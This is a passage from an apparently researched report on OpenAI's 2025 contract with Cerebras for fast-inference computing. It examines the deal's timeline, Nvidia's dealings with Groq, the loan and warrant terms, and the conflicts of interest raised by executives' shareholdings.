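OpenAI also had to judge whether Cerebras could build enough machines. Feldman told CNBC that his company had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs, with data centers in the United States and abroad. In a May interview, he said that earlier work for G42 had made Cerebras "ready", but also that it would try to increase manufacturing tenfold in 2026, about as fast as anyone in the history of hardware had done it. Its manufacturing partners first had to find electrical power and buildings, add production lines and make test equipment. So in late 2025 Cerebras had the experience to install large clusters, but it had not yet built most of the machines OpenAI would need.

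Cerebras raised its $1.1 billion and withdrew its plan to go public during these months. If Feldman's chronology is right, OpenAI was testing or negotiating at the time. The new money would have made Cerebras a safer supplier, but neither company has said how much this mattered in the talks.

Reuters reported that Nvidia had tried to buy Cerebras, but gave neither a date nor a price. According to the report, Nvidia approached several makers of SRAM-heavy chips, including Cerebras and Groq, after OpenAI had made its reservations about GPUs clear. Cerebras refused and went on to sign with OpenAI. It declined to comment on the report. Investors had valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion in September. By the following May, after the OpenAI contract and the public listing, it was worth about $63 billion.

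An approach from Nvidia would also have given OpenAI a reason to hurry, if OpenAI knew about it. If Nvidia had bought Cerebras, it could have decided whether OpenAI got the wafers and on what terms. Ilya Sutskever had raised a similar concern in 2017, when he asked why OpenAI should let Tesla buy Cerebras.

### From term sheet to contract

Feldman's "night before Thanksgiving" was Wednesday, November 26, 2025. Either side can usually still withdraw after signing a term sheet. The companies signed the final contract on December 24.

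That is 28 days, or exactly four weeks. On the podcast, Feldman first said, correctly, that the contract came "four weeks later". Moments afterwards he spoke of four and a half weeks, and then of doing such a deal in "twenty four days". Podcast Digest included the last figure in its list of headlines. Feldman may have confused the length of the negotiation with the date of the signing. Or he may have been counting from Monday, December 1, the first working day after the holiday weekend, which gives 24 days if both December 1 and December 24 are included.

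More importantly, all three figures cover only the last stage. The contract came 141 days, about 20 weeks, after the release of gpt-oss-120B on August 5, and counting from Altman's call would make the period longer. This is why Reuters wrote in January of months of negotiations, while Feldman boasted in May of a deal in a few weeks. By the last stage, the trials had persuaded OpenAI's engineers and the term sheet had presumably settled the main terms, so the lawyers had less left to negotiate.

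Four weeks was still fast for a contract of this size. Feldman said the two sides worked seven days a week and that OpenAI used several law firms. He thought the speed was typical of 2025, when companies rushing to meet demand did things he would earlier have thought impossible. His other example was Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin and a Cerebras customer, which bought its competitor Windsurf over a weekend.

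Feldman also told the Wall Street Journal in January that the deal had been signed nearly two months earlier, according to insideHPC. He was most likely counting from the term sheet, which was seven weeks old when the companies announced the deal, since the contract was only three weeks old. The difference matters because it determines whether the deal came before or after Nvidia's agreement with Groq.

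The contract date is the only part of the chronology with strong support from outside the interviews. Securities filings date OpenAI's commitment to Christmas Eve, as Cory Weinberg pointed out in The Information. Such filings are much better evidence than a recollection on a podcast because companies face legal penalties for false statements in them.

The companies kept the contract private for three weeks. In his January 12 interview, Feldman talked about demand for fast inference and named Cognition as a leading customer, according to TBPN Digest's summary, which does not mention OpenAI. On January 13, The Information reported that Cerebras was in talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation of more than $22 billion, almost three times its September valuation. The companies announced the contract on January 14.

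### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq had been working on fast inference for almost as long as Cerebras. Jonathan Ross, one of the inventors of Google's TPU, founded it in 2016. Its chip, the language processing unit (LPU), stores a model's weights in SRAM, as Cerebras's does. Each LPU has only hundreds of megabytes of SRAM, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). At 500 megabytes per chip, a service would need 130 LPUs to hold the 65 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120B, compared with two Cerebras wafers.

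On December 24, CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq for $20 billion. Its main source was Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had invested in Groq. The same day, Groq instead announced a non-exclusive license that let Nvidia use its inference technology. Ross and other employees, including Groq's president, Sunny Madra, would move to Nvidia. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and continue to run its cloud service. ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross* (2025) reported that Nvidia had told TechCrunch it was not acquiring Groq.

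According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company took a non-exclusive license and hired certain employees, but bought no shares in Groq, no customer contracts and no existing products. It paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, including interest, within a year. The deal was therefore legally a license, with a price of about $17 billion. Nvidia does not explain why this is lower than CNBC's figure of $20 billion. Pay promised to the new employees could account for some of the difference, since companies normally record such pay as a later expense.

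In economic terms, the deal looks more like a purchase than a license. Nvidia assigned only $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's existing technology. It recorded $14.4 billion, or 85 percent, as goodwill, the part of a price left after a buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. Nvidia attributed this goodwill mainly to Groq's workforce and future development of the technology. Companies record goodwill when they take over a business, not when they license a patent. In its accounts for the following quarter, NVIDIA (2026) listed the $3.96 billion it still owed as "accrued purchase consideration".

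On paper, the license also let Groq offer the same technology to others. But Reuters reported that Nvidia had hired away Groq's chip designers and that Groq was now concentrating on cloud software. OpenAI wanted large amounts of new capacity over several years, so it would have needed those designers for the next generation of chips. One of Reuters' sources said the Nvidia deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq.

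OpenAI had signed its term sheet with Cerebras four weeks before the news of Nvidia's deal with Groq, so that deal was not why OpenAI turned to Cerebras. OpenAI may have hurried to finish the contract when it learned that Groq was no longer available, or Nvidia may have hurried to hire Groq's engineers because it had heard about OpenAI's talks with Cerebras. Chip industry executives told Reuters that the hiring looked like an attempt to strengthen Nvidia's products in a changing market. Nvidia said only that Groq's technology fitted its plans. No source shows that either deal caused the other, and the timing may be a coincidence, since companies often try to finish contracts before the end of the year.

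The Groq deal did reduce the number of suppliers. In November, OpenAI was talking to at least two companies with fast SRAM chips, including Groq and Cerebras. By Christmas, Groq had lost its designers to Nvidia, and OpenAI had signed with Cerebras.

### Did Cerebras take the business from Nvidia?

Feldman used both deals to argue that Cerebras was winning. On January 12 he said that Nvidia had spent $20 billion to buy the second-best inference company, and that this proved fast inference was a market of its own. He was using CNBC's description of the deal, but the ranking was his own. devtake's *Cerebras files for an IPO again* quotes him as saying in the spring, around the time Cerebras filed to go public, that Nvidia had not wanted to lose OpenAI's fast-inference business, "and we took that from them".

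The first half of that claim is plausible. Nvidia tried to buy Cerebras, and when that failed it paid Groq about $17 billion for a license and a team of engineers. It probably wouldn't have done so if it thought GPUs were sufficient for every kind of inference. OpenAI, one of Nvidia's most important customers, had also made its dissatisfaction known.

The second half of the claim, that Cerebras took existing business from Nvidia, is more doubtful. It would mean that OpenAI bought fewer GPUs than it otherwise would have. Devtake says the deal "demolished a meaningful chunk" of what OpenAI paid Nvidia for inference, but gives no figures. OpenAI was short of computing power and described the Cerebras machines as an addition to its platform. At the start of February it still ran most of its inference on Nvidia's hardware and wanted faster chips for only about a tenth of the total. Winning a new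 order that Nvidia would have liked was an achievement for a company with $510 million in annual sales, but OpenAI did not have to cancel anything at Nvidia to place it.

Feldman made a better argument about the other suppliers in May 2026, when he said in Bloomberg Intelligence's *Cerebras After IPO* that OpenAI had only two vendors of AI accelerators in production, Cerebras and Nvidia. Reuters had reported in 2024 that OpenAI planned to use AMD chips through Microsoft's cloud, so his statement may hold only for vendors that OpenAI dealt with directly. If it is right, Cerebras machines were running for OpenAI before AMD's or Broadcom's, although both companies had signed their agreements first.

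Nvidia later regained some of the work that required speed. In October 2026 OpenAI chose Nvidia's GPUs for the "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, a product sold on its speed, which was also the reason OpenAI had gone to Cerebras.

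## What did the contract commit each side to?

OpenAI agreed to pay for 750 megawatts of computing capacity even if it did not use all of it, and Cerebras agreed to deliver the capacity in stages, by set deadlines, between 2026 and 2028. Press reports in January put the price at more than $10 billion, and Cerebras's prospectus put it at more than $20 billion. The order did not grow between January and May, so the January figure was too low. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing.

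The terms are spread over several documents. The Master Relationship Agreement (MRA), the warrant and an agreement on reselling the shares date from December 24, 2025, and the loan note from January 5, 2026. Cerebras filed the MRA with the Securities and Exchange Commission on May 4, leaving out passages it treats as confidential, and summarized the terms in its prospectus nine days later.

### Capacity and payment

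Cerebras plans to install the 750 megawatts in batches, which the prospectus calls tranches. Claw Times, an online publication, gives the schedule as 250 megawatts a year from 2026 through 2028. Cerebras gives no yearly figure in its summary of the deal, but it treats the "initial 250 MW" as a separate stage with its own loan and accounting rules, which fits that schedule.

OpenAI pays for each tranche for three or four years and can extend this to five. It could therefore use capacity that Cerebras installs at the end of 2028 until the end of 2033. The commitment is "take-or-pay", so OpenAI owes the fees even when machines sit idle, for example because it has moved a product from Cerebras to GPUs.

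OpenAI also reimburses Cerebras for certain data center costs, including rent, security, electricity and fitting out the buildings. This protects Cerebras if electricity prices rise, but Cerebras earns no profit on the reimbursements. They count as both revenue and cost, which makes the business look less profitable than it is. In 2025 Cerebras made a gross profit of 39 cents on each dollar of revenue. Adding 20 cents of reimbursed rent would leave that profit unchanged but cut the gross margin from 39 percent to 32.5 percent.

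OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, for installation by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. If OpenAI uses the option, the two companies would still have to agree on delivery dates. The extra capacity would cost about $33 billion at the same price per megawatt as the first 750 megawatts, but Cerebras has not said that the price would be the same.

### Was it $10 billion or $20 billion?

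The January figure came from anonymous sources, and both Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE gave it as the price of 750 megawatts. Gardizy and Pau later reported the higher figure in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*, citing several people with knowledge of the deal. Cerebras's founders also gave the higher figure for 750 megawatts in their letter to investors.

There is no sign in the capacity or the contract that OpenAI enlarged its order between January and May. OpenAI announced 750 megawatts on January 14, and the prospectus has the same number. The list of contracts that Cerebras (2026) filed on May 11 includes the December 24 agreement but no amendment to it.

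Cerebras's accounts are the strongest evidence that OpenAI's initial commitment exceeded $10 billion. Companies must disclose their "remaining performance obligations", usually called their order backlog, which is the revenue they expect from signed contracts but have not yet earned. Cerebras's backlog was $24.6 billion on December 31, 2025, one week after it signed with OpenAI and two weeks before the press reported a value of $10 billion for the contract. Cerebras attributes only "a significant amount" of the backlog to OpenAI. But if OpenAI's share had been just $10 billion, other customers would have needed to order the remaining $14.6 billion, and Cerebras's total revenue in 2025 was $510 million.

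Reimbursed costs cannot explain the $14.6 billion gap either. The backlog includes them only for the first 250 megawatts, because Cerebras considers the costs for later megawatts too uncertain to estimate. To account for the gap, they would have to be $58 million per megawatt, more than twice the contract's total price per megawatt.

So the contract was worth about $20 billion from the day the companies signed it. The January reports of "more than $10 billion" were technically correct. Their sources may have given a safe minimum or known only some of the terms, but nobody has publicly explained the difference.

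The choice of figure matters for anyone comparing the deal with other computing contracts, because it doubles the price of each megawatt:

| | January press reports | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | more than $10 billion | more than $20 billion |
| Price per megawatt | $13.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Per megawatt and year, four-year term | $3.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Per megawatt and year, three-year term | $4.4 million | $8.9 million |

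These figures are all minimums, since both totals are given as "more than" a round number. At $6.7 million a year, OpenAI pays about 76 cents for every kilowatt-hour the machines could draw. That is many times the price of industrial electricity, so nearly all of the money pays for the machines and the service.

### When the money arrives

OpenAI will use Cerebras's servers for much longer than the three years in which Cerebras installs them. Cerebras expects to record about 15 percent of its $24.6 billion backlog (about $3.7 billion) as revenue by the end of 2027, 43 percent ($10.6 billion) in 2028 and 2029, and the remaining 42 percent ($10.3 billion) after that. OpenAI may pay somewhat earlier than Cerebras records the revenue, but it will not have received most of the service within three years. Gardizy and Pau wrote that OpenAI would pay the $20 billion to use the servers over the next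 three years, and Claw Times also gave three years, but that is the installation period.

The revenue forecast also makes it possible to check the reported delivery schedule. Suppose Cerebras installs 250 megawatts at a steady pace in each of the three years, and each tranche then runs for four years. An average of 125 megawatts would be in service in 2026, 375 in 2027, 625 in 2028 and 750 in 2029, after which the first tranches would begin to expire. If revenue is proportional to the capacity in service, it would arrive as follows:

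| Period | Steady delivery, three-year terms | Steady delivery, four-year terms | Cerebras's forecast for its backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| 2028–2029 | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| 2030 and later | 22% | 38% | 42% |

The forecast is close to the result for four-year terms and far from the result for three-year terms. This supports the reported 250 megawatts a year and suggests that most tranches run for four years. It is not proof, because the backlog includes other customers, and late deliveries with shorter terms could produce a similar pattern.

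The backlog at the end of 2025 was 48 times that year's revenue. By November 2026 Cerebras was reporting a backlog of $26 billion.

### Deadlines and OpenAI's right to leave

Cerebras must deliver each tranche by a deadline, spread the capacity over a specified number of data centers and reach a minimum capacity, unless the companies agree otherwise. If it misses the deadlines or the service fails too often, OpenAI can terminate all or part of the agreement. Partial termination could let OpenAI drop a late tranche and keep the machines that already work.

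Cerebras depends on other companies to meet these deadlines. It writes in the prospectus that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its suppliers and buys some components from a single source. A shortage at one manufacturer could therefore make Cerebras miss a deadline without giving it a claim against the manufacturer.

Cerebras also warns that its data center leases run longer than its contracts with customers, are hard to terminate and often include substantial damages for leaving early. In March 2026 it leased a data center in Canada for ten years, at a minimum of about $2.2 billion. Cerebras does not say in its accounts whether the building is for OpenAI. If it is, OpenAI would pay for each tranche for at most five years, and Cerebras would have to find another customer for the rest of the lease.

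If Cerebras fell so far behind in 2027 that OpenAI canceled the whole contract, Cerebras would lose the future fees and might have to repay the loan at once, while still owing rent on the buildings. OpenAI would keep any shares it had already acquired but lose the fast capacity it had planned for, so canceling would be unattractive unless it had another supplier ready.

Cerebras has some protection in return. OpenAI cannot refuse capacity that arrives on time, and it cannot demand immediate repayment of the loan if the agreement ends because OpenAI committed a serious breach and failed to correct it. These terms don't guarantee that OpenAI will have the money, and Cerebras lists any decline in OpenAI's "ability or willingness to perform" among its business risks.

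### Exclusivity and joint design

The contract bars Cerebras from working with certain named competitors of OpenAI or selling them certain products and services. Cerebras does not identify these companies in its warning to investors, but writes that the restrictions may keep it from doing business with "major technology companies that are leading participants in the AI industry". Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in coding tools, would be an obvious candidate. Amazon and Microsoft can't be completely banned, since Cerebras made agreements with both in 2026.

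In 2017 Ilya Sutskever wanted exclusive access to Cerebras's chips so that OpenAI could get ahead of Google. The 2025 contract gives OpenAI a limited version of this, since Cerebras can still sell to most of the world but not to some of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI got this restriction without buying Cerebras, a step OpenAI's founders had considered necessary, or at least convenient, in 2017.

The restriction limits Cerebras's potential sales and makes it harder for the company to reduce its dependence on a few large customers. Cerebras presumably accepted it because an order worth about 40 times its annual revenue was worth more to it than the business it might have done with the excluded companies.

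The two companies also agreed to design future OpenAI models and future Cerebras hardware to suit each other. The founders call this "co-design" in their letter. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Cerebras describes it more modestly as "collaboration on engineering development and integrations", which could mean little more than adapting OpenAI's software to the machines. Its summary of the deal includes no budget, staffing or deadlines for the work.

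Real co-design could help with the wafer's main weakness, which is that it has only 44 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI could choose the number and size of a model's layers so that they divide evenly among wafers, or change how the model stores long conversations so that they use less memory. Cerebras would learn what OpenAI's next models need before it fixed the design of a new processor. Without co-design, Cerebras has to adapt its machines to models that developers designed for GPUs, as it did with gpt-oss-120B.

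### The $1 billion loan

OpenAI made the $1 billion Working Capital Loan to Cerebras in January 2026, before receiving any capacity under the contract. The loan was for engineering, expanding production and data centers. Like the earlier advance payments from G42 and MBZUAI, it helped Cerebras pay for building machines before they generated any revenue.

The loan carries interest of 6 percent a year, or about $60 million on the full amount. Cerebras repays it in equal installments over three years, starting after it has delivered the first 250 megawatts. If it finished that delivery at the end of 2026, it would repay about $333 million of principal a year from 2027 to 2029. The whole loan is due by December 31, 2032, so Cerebras would have to start repaying by the end of 2029 to spread the installments over the full three years. It can repay early without a penalty.

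Cerebras can repay some or all of the $1 billion loan with computing capacity, hardware or other services instead of cash, and OpenAI then waives the interest on that part. At the contract's average price, $1 billion buys about 37.5 megawatts for a full term, or 5 percent of the order. If Cerebras repaid everything in computing capacity, the loan would in effect be an interest-free advance payment.

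Cerebras says OpenAI can demand early repayment of the loan if the MRA ends for any reason other than an uncorrected material breach by OpenAI, or if there is a "trigger event", which the prospectus does not define. In either case, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding balance and interest immediately. OpenAI can also tell the bank holding the loan money to stop following Cerebras's instructions, and can decide what happens to the funds.

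This gives OpenAI more control than an ordinary advance payment would. A customer that has paid in advance may have to sue to get its money back, but OpenAI can take control of any of the money Cerebras has not yet spent. The note is also secured, so OpenAI has a claim on collateral if Cerebras cannot pay.

At the end of 2025 Cerebras had about $1.34 billion in cash and marketable securities, and repaying $1 billion would have used up three-quarters of it. The danger shrank in 2026, as private investors put in another $1 billion early in the year and the public offering in May raised $5.4 billion after bank fees. Cerebras could then have survived a demand for repayment, though losing the contract would have done far more damage.

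### The warrant

OpenAI's warrant covers 33,445,026 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or $334.45 in total, so the shares are effectively free once they vest. They are non-voting Class N shares, but each one normally converts into an ordinary Class A share when the holder sells it. OpenAI can require Cerebras to register the shares with the regulator so that OpenAI can sell them to the public.

The shares vest in three groups:

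| Condition for vesting | Shares | Part of the warrant | Value at $82.02 | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan | 4,459,337 | 13.3% | $366 million | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI has paid certain fees | 5,574,171 | 16.7% | $457 million | $1,031 million |
| Delivery dates for up to 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | 70.0% | $1,920 million | $4,331 million |
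| Total | 33,445,026 | 100% | $2,743 million | $6,187 million |

Cerebras estimated that its shares were worth $82.02 each when it granted the warrant in December 2025, and it sold shares at $185 in its public offering the following May. The warrant more than doubled in value in those five months, although its terms did not change. The $6.2 billion figure is based on the May price, so it overstates the value of what Cerebras gave OpenAI when the two companies signed.

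The shares tied to the loan vested in January 2026. Those tied to market value vest with the fee payments or when Cerebras's market value, based on its average share price over 30 days, exceeds $40 billion, whichever comes first. Cerebras had about 219 million shares after the offering, so the average price had to exceed roughly $183, almost exactly the offering price. Soon after the listing, Cerebras was worth about $63 billion.

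In July 2026 OpenAI acquired 10,033,508 Cerebras shares. The number equals the loan shares and the market-value shares combined:

4,459,337 + 5,574,171 = 10,033,508

Because the match is exact, OpenAI almost certainly exercised these two parts of the warrant in full and acquired none of the delivery shares at that time. The date also fits, because Cerebras had been trading for more than 30 days by July. The number alone does not show whether the market value or the fee payments satisfied the condition, since either would have released the same shares. OpenAI paid about $100 for the shares, which were worth $1.86 billion at the offering price and made up about 4.4 percent of the company.

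The remaining 70 percent of the warrant shares vest only as Cerebras reaches the delivery dates, and OpenAI can get all of them only by ordering the full 2 gigawatts. Cerebras's prospectus does not break these shares down by tranche. If they were spread evenly over the 2,000 megawatts, about 8.8 million would vest with the 750 megawatts that OpenAI has already ordered, and 14.6 million would depend on the option. At $185 a share, the latter would be worth $2.7 billion, a considerable incentive for OpenAI to order more. With the whole warrant, OpenAI would own about 13 percent of Cerebras if the company issued no other shares.

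The warrant also works as a discount on the computing. Assuming the same even spread, OpenAI would receive 18.8 million shares for completing the original order. At the offering price, those shares would be worth $3.5 billion, or 17 percent of $20 billion, and would lower the effective price from $26.7 million per megawatt to about $22 million. At the December valuation, the discount would be 8 percent. OpenAI's saving therefore depends on the price it gets for the shares.

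Accountants treat the warrant as a discount too. Cerebras has to subtract the warrant's value from the revenue it reports, even though OpenAI pays the full invoice in cash. That value is fixed at the December figure of $82.02 a share, however high the stock rises later. The loan shares and market-value shares alone will reduce reported revenue by about $823 million over the life of the contract. The warrant that Cerebras gave G42 in the same month works the same way. Its 1.86 million shares will reduce reported revenue by $152.4 million, and the reductions could continue until October 2031.

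OpenAI had made a similar arrangement with another chip company, AMD, less than three months before the Cerebras contract. AMD issued OpenAI a warrant under a supply agreement of October 5, 2025. In that document, AMD describes the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign and an incentive to buy its products in large quantities. Although OpenAI was short of computing power, suppliers wanted its business enough to offer it their own shares.

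Amazon got less generous terms from Cerebras in March 2026. Its warrant covers up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each, and most of the shares vest only if Amazon buys far more than it did in its first order. At the offering price, Amazon would gain at most $229 million from its warrant, compared with almost $6.2 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI had made a much larger commitment, when Cerebras was still a private company that got most of its revenue from Abu Dhabi.

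The warrant expires on December 24, 2035, or five business days after OpenAI has no purchase commitments or payments left under the contract, whichever comes first. If the partnership ended early, OpenAI would have only a few days to buy any vested shares and would lose the rest.

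## Did personal shareholdings and mutual financing influence the deal?

Altman and Brockman both owned Cerebras shares when OpenAI signed the contract, so each had a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that the shares changed OpenAI's decision, and they were worth very little compared with the contract or with either man's other wealth. OpenAI itself has a much larger interest in Cerebras as its customer, lender and shareholder, the kind of arrangement critics call circular.

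### What the two men owned

Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017 and held 89,373 shares at the end of 2025, according to Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*, which cites Business Insider's reading of court documents. Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* puts Brockman's holding at about 78,000 shares, and The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* at roughly 77,000. Both figures are probably roundings of the same number, since Glitchwire values the shares at $14.4 million at the offering price, which implies about 77,800.

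Glitchwire is also the only source for when Brockman bought his shares, which it says was in 2017. Neither man's purchase price is public. The Information reports that the venture firm Foundation Capital paid about $16 a share in 2018. At that price, Altman's whole holding would have cost $1.4 million, though he may have paid less in 2017 or bought some shares later at a higher price.

| Date and price per share | Altman's shares | Brockman's shares |
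|---|---|---|
| September 2025, private round, about $36 | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| December 2025, Cerebras's own estimate, $82.02 | $7.3 million | $6.4 million |
| Early 2026, private round, $89 | $8.0 million | $6.9 million |
| May 2026, offering price, $185 | $16.5 million | $14.4 million |
| May 14, 2026, first day's close, $311 | $27.8 million | $24.3 million |

A document shown at the trial valued Altman's stake at $3.2 million on December 31, 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). That valuation matches the share price from the September round. Cerebras estimated that its shares were worth more than twice as much in December, the month it signed with OpenAI.

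Other people at OpenAI besides Altman and Brockman had an interest in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the company's website also lists Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, as investors. The sizes of their stakes are not public.

### The conflict in 2017

Brockman told the court on May 4, 2026, that he had owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). He was therefore discussing with Musk a merger that could have made him money, because OpenAI or Tesla would have had to pay Cerebras's shareholders, including him, to buy the company.

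The published testimony does not settle whether he bought the shares before OpenAI began examining Cerebras or during the talks. If he bought them before, he may simply have liked the company and then recommended it. Buying them during the talks would be more serious, because he would have been investing in a company while OpenAI was investigating it, possibly with information that other investors lacked.

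Musk's lawyers claimed in legal filings that he had not known about all of these investments, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. Glitchwire writes that neither Altman nor Brockman told him. Under cross-examination, Brockman reportedly acknowledged the overlap but said it "wasn't something on my mind".

In 2017 Altman also gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages his personal wealth, then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, learned of this from Altman and warned Musk that Brockman might feel "greater allegiance to Sam". WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that Brockman testified he and Altman disclosed the arrangement when Musk asked. No source shows whether Altman's family office held any Cerebras shares, but the arrangement makes Brockman less convincing as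 an independent check on Altman's business dealings.

### What Musk's lawyers argued

Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, cited Cerebras as one of several examples of self-dealing. He asked Brockman whether his Cerebras shares had become more valuable because of OpenAI's contract, which had raised the company's valuation to $23 billion. Brockman conceded this was possible, according to The Verge's *We finished with the Microsoft investment pretty quickly*.

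Eight days later Molo questioned Altman about the contract. Molo had a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, in which Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in total. Altman's Cerebras stake was listed at only $3.2 million, while his stake in the fusion company Helion was worth $1.7 billion.

Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself from transactions as appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's questions about his Cerebras shares, and Cerebras declined to comment.

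The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not show whether Altman or Brockman handled their conflicts properly. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

A week after the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of non-profit, labor and philanthropic groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the Cerebras contract. It called the shareholdings "evidence of self-dealing" and said they triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and section 5233 of the state's corporations code, which covers transactions in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. A charity can defend such a deal by showing that directors without an interest approved it, knew about the conflict, and had good reason to think the terms were fair and no better deal was available.

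Section 5233 may not apply here. OpenAI's business is now a for-profit corporation controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and lawyers could dispute which of the two was the party to the deal. They could also dispute whether a few million dollars is a "material" interest for someone as rich as Altman.

In July, two members of the coalition wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI (Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*). They did not say that the investigation concerned Cerebras.

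### Did Altman stay out of the decision?

Altman's general answer about recusal does not show what he did in the Cerebras deal. He gave more detail about two other companies, Helion and Reddit. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI made its 2024 agreement with Helion, and that he did not sign it. But he testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. When OpenAI negotiated with Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder, he had other people in the room and left the final terms to the board. Molo said Altman had led those negotiations, and Altman called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal".

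By that standard, an executive can start and conduct a negotiation as long as someone else approves the result. Feldman says the Cerebras deal began with a call from Altman in the summer of 2025. If so, Altman took part in the process, though he may have left the approval to others. D'Angelo, as a director with Cerebras shares, would also have had to abstain for the approval to be fully independent.

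No published testimony or company statement shows who approved the Cerebras contract, or whether Altman, Brockman or D'Angelo took part. The most useful evidence would probably be the records of OpenAI's audit committee, which the board set up to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for those records on May 8 as part of an inquiry into whether companies use non-profit money to inflate the value of startups. Its letter discusses Helion at length but does not mention Cerebras.

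OpenAI's board could have known about Altman's stake in Cerebras, because The Information named the company among his investments at least a year and a half before the contract. But the stake was too small for Cerebras to report in its securities filings, so its exact size became public only through the trial.

### How much could they gain?

Brockman had little financial incentive to have OpenAI overpay Cerebras. He owned about 0.036 percent of Cerebras, so if OpenAI had paid $200 million too much, or 1 percent of the contract, his share of the extra money would have been about $71,000. He also owned almost $30 billion of OpenAI, or about 3.5 percent of a company worth roughly $850 billion according to TokenFeed's *Sam Altman's investments attract the kind of attention he didn't schedule*. The same overpayment would have cost him about $7 million through that stake, about 100 times what he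 would have gained.

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he would not have borne that loss. His share of the $200 million would have been about $82,000.

Altman and Brockman had more to gain from the contract being signed than from its price. A large order from OpenAI showed investors that Cerebras could win a customer outside Abu Dhabi. Between the September 2025 funding round and the one in early 2026, the value of Altman's shares rose by about $4.7 million and Brockman's by $4.1 million. The contract probably caused much of this increase, though demand for fast inference was growing anyway. Altman's gain was about 0.1 percent of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion.

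The shareholdings are small enough to make a corrupt motive unlikely, but they still create a conflict of interest. To show that they influenced the decision, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI rejected a better offer, paid too much or ignored objections from its staff. Some evidence of this kind exists for Helion. The House committee's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman proposed a $500 million investment by OpenAI, at more than six times Helion's previous valuation, and that some employees were "unnerved". No comparable report has appeared about Cerebras. OpenAI's staff had complained about slow answers from GPUs, and the company was also talking to Groq, so it had a business reason to buy from Cerebras.

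Altman had followed Cerebras as a shareholder for eight years, which may have made it easier for him to call Feldman or for Feldman's investors to reach him. A rival without that connection might have had to work harder to get OpenAI's attention.

### How the money moves between OpenAI and Cerebras

OpenAI's own stake is a separate issue, because any profit from it belongs to the company and not to its executives. The money moves like this:

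1. OpenAI lends Cerebras $1 billion and receives a warrant for almost free shares.
2. Cerebras uses the loan to build machines and prepare data centers.
3. OpenAI pays Cerebras more than $20 billion over several years to use the machines.
4. Investors see the large order and pay more for Cerebras shares.
5. OpenAI's shares become more valuable, and it can sell them to help pay its bills, including those from Cerebras.

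OpenAI's order raises the value of Cerebras, and the higher value makes the order cheaper for OpenAI. At the first day's closing price, all the shares covered by OpenAI's warrant would have been worth $10.4 billion, about half the price of the contract, although most had not vested. An outside investor who takes the order as proof of demand can't easily tell how much OpenAI would have bought without the shares.

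The Information made this criticism in May 2026 under the headline "OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers". It estimated that OpenAI would own roughly 3 percent of Cerebras within weeks of the listing and could eventually own 11 percent. These percentages appear to be based on a share count that includes all the options and warrants that could still become shares, so they are lower than percentages based only on shares already issued. The Information used that broader count when it valued Cerebras at $56 billion, which implies about 303 million shares, and the warrant's 33.4 million shares are 11 percent of that total.

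Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could get much of its stake without spending the $20 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI had the shares tied to the loan and to Cerebras's market value, though Cerebras had yet to deliver most of the 750 megawatts.

The stake also gives OpenAI a reason to promote its supplier. Altman appeared in a video for Cerebras's public offering and called its chips "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now". When he described Cerebras as a close partner in October, the stock rose as much as 9.5 percent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). A 9.5 percent rise from the offering price would add about $176 million to the value of OpenAI's shares and $1.6 million to Altman's, if he still held all of them.

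The arrangement can also make a downturn worse. If OpenAI ran short of money and cut its payments, Cerebras would lose its largest source of expected revenue and might struggle to repay the loan. OpenAI's Cerebras shares would lose value when it most needed to sell them.

### The case for the arrangement

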